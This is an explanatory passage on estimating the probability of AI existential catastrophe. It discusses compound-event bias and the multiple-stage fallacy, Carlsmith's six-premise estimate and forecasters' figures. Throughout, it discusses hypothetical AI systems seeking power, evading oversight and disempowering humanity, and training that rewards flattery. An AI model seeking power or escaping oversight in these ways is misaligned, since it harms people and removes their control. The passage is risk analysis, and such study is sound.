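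These numbers come from treating options as equally likely when nothing is known about them, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial. They also don't apply to a forecaster whose 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed. But they show that someone who judges a later layer without imagining that the earlier ones have failed will trust it too much and rate destruction too unlikely.

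Grossi adds that attempting one layer can weaken another. If a ban cuts research funding and someone builds a powerful system anyway, overseers may be less prepared for it than if nobody had tried the ban. He compares this with nuclear power, where accidents arguably reduced research funding and so delayed safer reactors.

Compound-event bias can also return when a forecaster estimates a single part, if that part is itself a compound event judged by feel. Oversight, for example, has to keep working for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even if safety is usually ahead of danger, occasional periods in which a new capability outruns the safeguards will accumulate. If oversight had a 99.9% chance of holding in any year, independently of other years, its chance of holding for 3,000 years would be only 5%. Someone who starts from the near certainty of a single year will probably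 estimate a much higher chance, and so underestimate the chance of destruction. But the risk may not be constant. If most of it falls in the first few decades, the chance of oversight holding for 3,000 years could be close to its chance of holding for those decades.

Omissions cause a different error. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, pointed out that the four stories may leave out ways to survive. For example, many superhuman systems might coexist and stop one another from destroying humanity. Each survival story that a forecaster misses makes the estimate of destruction too high. Most earlier arguments, such as Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument, instead describe ways for catastrophe to happen, so a missed route makes the estimate too low.

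Whether these omissions add to compound-event bias or offset it depends on how the estimate is structured, though this too is an inference. With layers of safety, combining the probabilities intuitively and missing a layer both push the estimate of catastrophe up. With a list of routes to catastrophe, intuitive combination and missing a route both push it down. With a single chain of steps, intuitive combination pushes the estimate up, while ignoring other routes pushes it down.

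In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their method gives an upper limit but doubted that the limit is much too high. They compared the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. Such a list rarely misses the real reason. The comparison favours their method, because everyone has seen many friends skip parties and nobody has seen a society survive extremely powerful AI. Even with cars, which are far more familiar, people shown incomplete fault trees gave too little weight to the missing causes.

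Adding a layer for "other survival stories" doesn't settle the estimate. Grossi calculates that one extra layer with a 50% chance of working halves it from 6.25% to 3.1%, and four such layers cut it to 0.4%. A 50% chance for each of four more layers seems generous, since these stories would have to work after all the known ones had failed, but there is no record from which to calculate a better figure.

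Dung proposed using both methods, with the destruction stories giving a lower limit for the chance of catastrophe and the survival stories giving an upper one. The limits hold only if the numbers for the listed stories are about right. Naming separate cases tends to raise their total, so a forecaster who estimates many unlikely routes to catastrophe one at a time may give each too high a chance. The supposed lower limit could then be above the true figure. Comparing the two limits is a partial check, because if the lower one is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong, but it doesn't show which.

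## Published AI risk estimates and the dispute over multiplying stages

Several of the best-known estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe come from people who assigned probabilities to each stage and multiplied them. Multiplying keeps compound-event bias out of the step that combines the stages, but critics say the method has a different bias that makes the estimates too low. Nobody can check the estimates against an outcome yet, so they are best read as case reports of how a person or group arrived at a number and how easily that number could have been different.

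### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. He wrote the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. His estimate concerns what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people.

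He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
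| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded his estimate to 5% and considered adding a percentage point or two for cases where AI systems seize power without every premise being true. Using low-end numbers for the premises gave about 1%, and using high-end numbers gave about 40%. His central estimate also varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

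In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, and the note in the report gives only the new total. Making the first premise, about how soon APS systems will arrive, certain would raise the product only to 7.9%, so if he still multiplied, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise. The changes need not have been large, since six premises at 0.61 each multiply to about 5%, and six at 0.68 multiply to about 10%.

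### The Trump forecast

Yudkowsky's usual example of the multiple-stage fallacy is a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about an even chance at each and put Trump's overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

An even chance may be a fair initial estimate for each hurdle, but the product rule uses the chance of clearing each hurdle given that Trump has cleared the earlier ones. Suppose there was a 0.2 chance that his support was too solid for the usual setbacks to hurt him, in which case he would clear each hurdle with a probability of 0.95. Otherwise, he would clear each with a probability of 0.4. His initial chance at each hurdle is then 0.51, and multiplying six of those gives 0.02. But a candidate who has cleared three hurdles probably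 has solid support, so his chance at the fourth is 0.82. The correct chance of clearing all six is 0.15.

A forecaster can estimate the chance of each stage given the earlier ones and still not update enough. Max Harms, who researches AI alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yudkowsky as warning that people have to update far enough after each stage. Carlsmith's fifth premise can require a large update. To judge it, a forecaster has to imagine that AI systems have already done more damage than six Hurricane Katrinas, although companies and governments had strong reasons to prevent it. A forecaster who had expected them to handle warnings well must ask whether they can be trusted with the next problem. Carlsmith thought such a world would be in a dire position, but that people might still organize an effective response.

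Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid extreme probabilities. A forecaster who hesitates to assign 0.95 to each of six stages and assigns 0.8 instead gets a total of 0.26 rather than 0.74. With enough stages, this habit can make almost any outcome look improbable.

The random misreading that Costello and Watts describe would have a similar effect. If it turned each 0.95 into 0.86, the six stages would multiply to 0.40. But it would also raise a stage at 0.05 to 0.14, and that change alone would nearly triple the product. Avoiding extreme numbers therefore makes the answer too low only if most of the stages are in fact likely.

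Staged estimates are also too low when they treat an optional step as required. Trump lost the Iowa caucuses in 2016 and still won the nomination, so a forecaster who had made winning Iowa a stage would have multiplied by the probability of an event Trump did not need.

One surprising nomination is weak evidence against Silver's method, since events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Someone would have to compare many staged forecasts with what happened to show that multiplying stages usually gives estimates that are too low. No collection of such forecasts and their outcomes appears to exist.

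### What the criticism leaves standing

The multiplication causes none of these faults. By the product rule, if every stage is required and every probability is right given the earlier stages, the product is right too. A critic who thinks 5% is too low has to say which premise should have a higher probability or which route to catastrophe is missing from the list.

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's argument and listed similar worries himself. He replies that reducing an argument to very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better, and that some events do need many conditions to hold. The experiments support him. When Fischhoff's subjects looked at three spinners and judged the whole chain directly, their answers were far too high.

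Carlsmith's product is only a lower limit, and how far it falls below the full risk depends on how often a catastrophe of this kind would happen without all six premises being true. The first premise would almost certainly be true, because AI systems of this kind can hardly disempower humanity before 2070 if nobody can build them by then. The second and third are less certain. Carlsmith notes that someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy a system that did not look attractive to deploy. If he is right to add a percentage point or two for such cases, the six premises cover about 70% to 85% of the risk.

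Missing routes therefore explain little of the gap between 5% and some other people's much higher estimates, at least for the risk from AI systems seeking power. If the method produces a badly misleading estimate, the main cause is the probabilities assigned to the stages.

### Three premises instead of six

In an appendix, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises. He put the probability at 65% that people can build APS systems, 35% that harmless ones are much harder to build than harmful ones that still look attractive, and 20% that the harmful ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%, so halving the number of premises left his estimate almost unchanged.

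This is a weak check, as he more or less admits. He was used to thinking in six premises, and he tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions. Someone who had never seen the longer argument would have been a better subject.

He also reversed both versions, so that each premise became a reason to expect that things will be fine, and got about 95% each time. The formula had to give the same answer as before, because each reversed probability is 100% minus the original one. Someone judging by feel might have answered differently, because safety can come about by many routes.

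In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith collected comments and probabilities from the report's outside reviewers. One of them, Nate Soares, thinks that humanity survives only if many things go right. He gave an 85% probability that APS systems arrive by 2070, 95% that making them harmless is difficult, and 95% that an existential catastrophe follows if both of those hold. These multiply to 77%. Carlsmith had reached 5% with nearly the same three stages in his shorter structure, so the number of stages can't explain their disagreement.

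Soares expected governments and companies to respond incompetently. He also thought there is only a narrow range of ability in which an AI system could do enormous damage and humans could still stop it. If he is right about that range, a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage can usually go on to take control, so Carlsmith's fifth premise should be close to certain once the fourth is true. Raising its probability from 40% to 95%, with the other estimates unchanged, lifts Carlsmith's total from 5% to 12%.

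### Did the reviewers judge the whole separately?

A forecaster's direct estimate for the whole argument would be a useful check on the product of the premise probabilities. The reviewers' table has a column for the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070, with a note that these figures did not have to come from the premises. Among the ten reviewers who gave a plain number for at least five of the six premises, the overall figures range from 0.00002% to 65%.

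For nine of the ten reviewers, multiplying the stage probabilities gives the overall figure or comes very close to it. Those nine evidently multiplied, so their overall figures are not separate judgments and can't be used to check the product. The tenth reviewer, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry, put the overall chance at 65%, but this reviewer's six stage probabilities multiply to 44%. Raising them by about six percentage points on average would close the gap. Whether the 65% is too high or the stage probabilities are too low depends on which a reader trusts more.

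The table also suggests that a person's general outlook affects their estimate for every stage. The two reviewers who gave 75% to the difficulty of alignment gave 80% and 95% to disempowerment, and one who gave the first premise of the pair 0.1% gave the second 0.5%. Someone who is unsure which outlook is right shouldn't average the estimates for each stage and then multiply the averages. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a pessimist who gives each of six stages 0.9 and an optimist who gives each 0.3 are equally likely to be right. Averaging each stage first gives 0.6, and multiplying six of those gives about 5%. But the pessimist's product is 53% and the optimist's is close to zero, so the forecaster's chance of catastrophe should be their average, about 27%.

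In such a case the risk is also "probably" tiny, since there is an even chance that the optimist is right. The choice of summary statistic can therefore change the headline figure a great deal. Across twelve reviewers' overall estimates, the average is 17% and the median is under 3%, including Soares and treating one reviewer's answer of less than 0.001% as zero. The median describes the typical reviewer, but the average is the right figure for someone who considers all twelve equally likely to be right and wants a single probability of catastrophe.

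### The superforecasters' answers

The company Good Judgment had superforecasters assess the same six premises. Carlsmith, in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that they first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and updated their forecasts for the last time in May 2023. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's original figures and with the medians of the ten outside reviewers:

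| | Original report | Outside reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 64% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 57% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 10% | 0.2% |
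| Overall figure | 5% | 3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. This gap could come from compound-event bias if they judged the overall risk intuitively and set it too high, or from the multiple-stage fallacy if their probabilities for the individual premises were too low.

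But the gap could also exist if every superforecaster had multiplied correctly, because the median of several products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises. The first gives both a probability of 0.2, the second gives 0.2 and 0.9, and the third gives 0.9 and 0.2. The median for each premise is 0.2, and multiplying those medians gives 0.04. The forecasters' own products are 0.04, 0.18 and 0.18, so the median product is 0.18, more than four times as high.

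Among the outside reviewers, this effect is large enough to matter. The product of their median stage estimates is 10%, while their median overall estimate is 3%. The gap runs in the opposite direction, even though nearly all of them multiplied the stages. A fivefold difference between group medians is therefore not good evidence of either bias.

At least one superforecaster also seems to have multiplied the probabilities. This person gave the six premises 80%, 90%, 37.5%, 37.5%, 0.1% and 0.1%, and put the overall chance at 0.000009%, close to the product of 0.00001%.

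The survey described the worry that forecasters might not allow for the earlier premises or might avoid extreme probabilities. It then asked them whether the product of their probabilities differed much from the number they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith does not summarise the answers, though a good summary would be better evidence about the multiple-stage fallacy than the medians are.

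The superforecasters also answered a question that did not split the catastrophe into stages. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the two answers imply a risk of about 2.4%. This is more than twice their figure for the six premises and about twelve times the product of their medians. But this question allowed another 130 years for the catastrophe, so the higher figure may be reasonable.

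Most of the difference between Carlsmith and the superforecasters comes from the fifth premise. The superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI systems which had done more than a trillion dollars of damage would disempower humanity. Yudkowsky would probably suspect that they had not fully imagined a world where things had already gone so wrong. They could reply that a trillion dollars is a small share of the world economy and that people have recovered from far worse. Who is right depends on what AI systems and governments would do in that world, which cannot be worked out from the rules of probability.

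The last premise depends partly on a value judgment about whether a future in which AI systems hold the power would be bad. Carlsmith gives this as a reason not to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing the superforecasters' median of 40% for this premise with his 95% raises the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

He moved only somewhat toward their view. The arguments in their reviews had not changed his mind much, and he was unsure how far to trust their raw numbers on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He still counted the result as some evidence against his own view, since higher numbers would have made him more confident in it.

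### A dispute over five stages

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and put the chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Harms wrote a long reply, which sets out the estimate in five stages and in a wording that Bentham's Bulldog accepted:

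| Way the danger could end | Chance, given that the earlier ways failed | Chance that the danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods that make it safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| People catch the AI misbehaving and ban it until it is safe | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is not able to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

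Bentham's Bulldog does not find 2.6% reassuring. He thinks his readers are much more likely to be killed by a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident, and he encourages them to work on preventing it.

He had also anticipated the objection. As Harms quotes him, he agrees that someone who uses enough stages and enough false modesty can make almost any event look improbable. But he says he asked for each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages had gone badly. He distinguishes his case from Silver's forecast because Trump, after passing three hurdles, would very likely pass the rest, while a ban might still succeed even if training had left AI misaligned. He adds that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying the many probabilities an argument depends on. He calls this the conjunction fallacy, but his description is closer to compound-event bias.

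Harms replies that telling oneself to assume the earlier stages is not enough. He objects to Bentham's Bulldog taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by how uncertain such claims usually are. In his counterexample, humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, and a forecaster judges that each year, taken alone, feels about 99% safe. Multiplying gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The estimate for any one year sounds modest, but the forecaster has no real picture of a world that has already lived with superintelligence for 67 years. The example also shows that splitting survival into stages can make doom look too likely.

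The second and third stages show how much the total depends on whether each estimate takes earlier failures into account. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that alignment is an easy problem. If it is easy, ordinary training and better methods each have a 0.9 chance of working, and if it is hard, each has a chance of about 0.23. Considered alone, each approach then has a 0.7 chance of working. But if ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably hard, and better methods have only a 0.39 chance. Using that figure would double Bentham's Bulldog's total to about 5%. If his 70% for better methods already allows for the earlier failure, the total stays at 2.6%, but readers can't tell from the number alone whether it does.

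Harms also names routes that the five stages leave out. Someone could direct an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible. Bentham's Bulldog separately gives this danger 8%, three times the figure for misalignment. A single hostile system could hold humanity to ransom even if most systems were safe. Or people could gradually lose their place as AI systems outcompete them. These omissions matter more than the ones in Carlsmith's list if the question is how likely AI is to bring ruin of any kind.

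Even so, much of the dispute is about AI rather than arithmetic. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that training on human approval has produced friendly systems and may go on doing so. Harms thinks that such training rewards telling people what they want to hear, and that today's systems look friendly mainly because they are too weak to do real harm. If Harms is right, the 70% for ordinary training is far too high, whatever the number of stages. But Harms concedes in a note that he may have misread this stage, because Bentham's Bulldog probably meant ordinary methods in general and not only training on human feedback, in which case the two were estimating different events.

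### Judging by feel and multiplying poor numbers

Compound-event bias and the multiple-stage fallacy push the estimate for a chain of events in opposite directions, but they can both be real because they affect different steps. The bias, which was found in laboratory studies, arises when someone combines the stages intuitively, while the fallacy arises when someone puts poor estimates into a correct formula.

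A forecaster can put the chance of each stage too low and the chance of all the stages together higher than those numbers imply. Suppose a catastrophe needs six stages, each with a true chance of 0.9 given the earlier ones, so that the chance of all six is 0.53. A forecaster who avoids high numbers gives each stage 0.8, and multiplying these gives 0.26. If the same forecaster instead estimates the overall chance by intuition and adjusts only halfway from 0.8 to 0.26, the answer is 0.53, which is correct because the two errors cancel out.

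Now suppose that each stage really has a chance of 0.8. The forecaster writes down the same numbers and again gets 0.26 from the formula and 0.53 by feel. This time the formula is right, and the answer by feel is about twice as high as it should be. Because the forecaster sees the same two figures in both cases, he or she needs evidence about the stages, or a record of how accurate similar estimates have been, to know which figure to trust.

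Carlsmith's fifth premise is a compound event that a forecaster estimates by intuition. It is partly conjunctive, since AI systems would have to escape early attempts to stop them, gain enough resources and keep control afterwards. But it is also partly disjunctive, because Carlsmith lists many ways they could gain power, including money, persuasion, new technology and weapons. His 40% could therefore be too high or too low.

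He suggests that splitting the argument into more premises might reveal conditions hidden in the current ones. Each split would leave the forecaster less to combine intuitively, but it would also add another number that the forecaster might push toward the middle and another condition to keep in mind while judging later stages.
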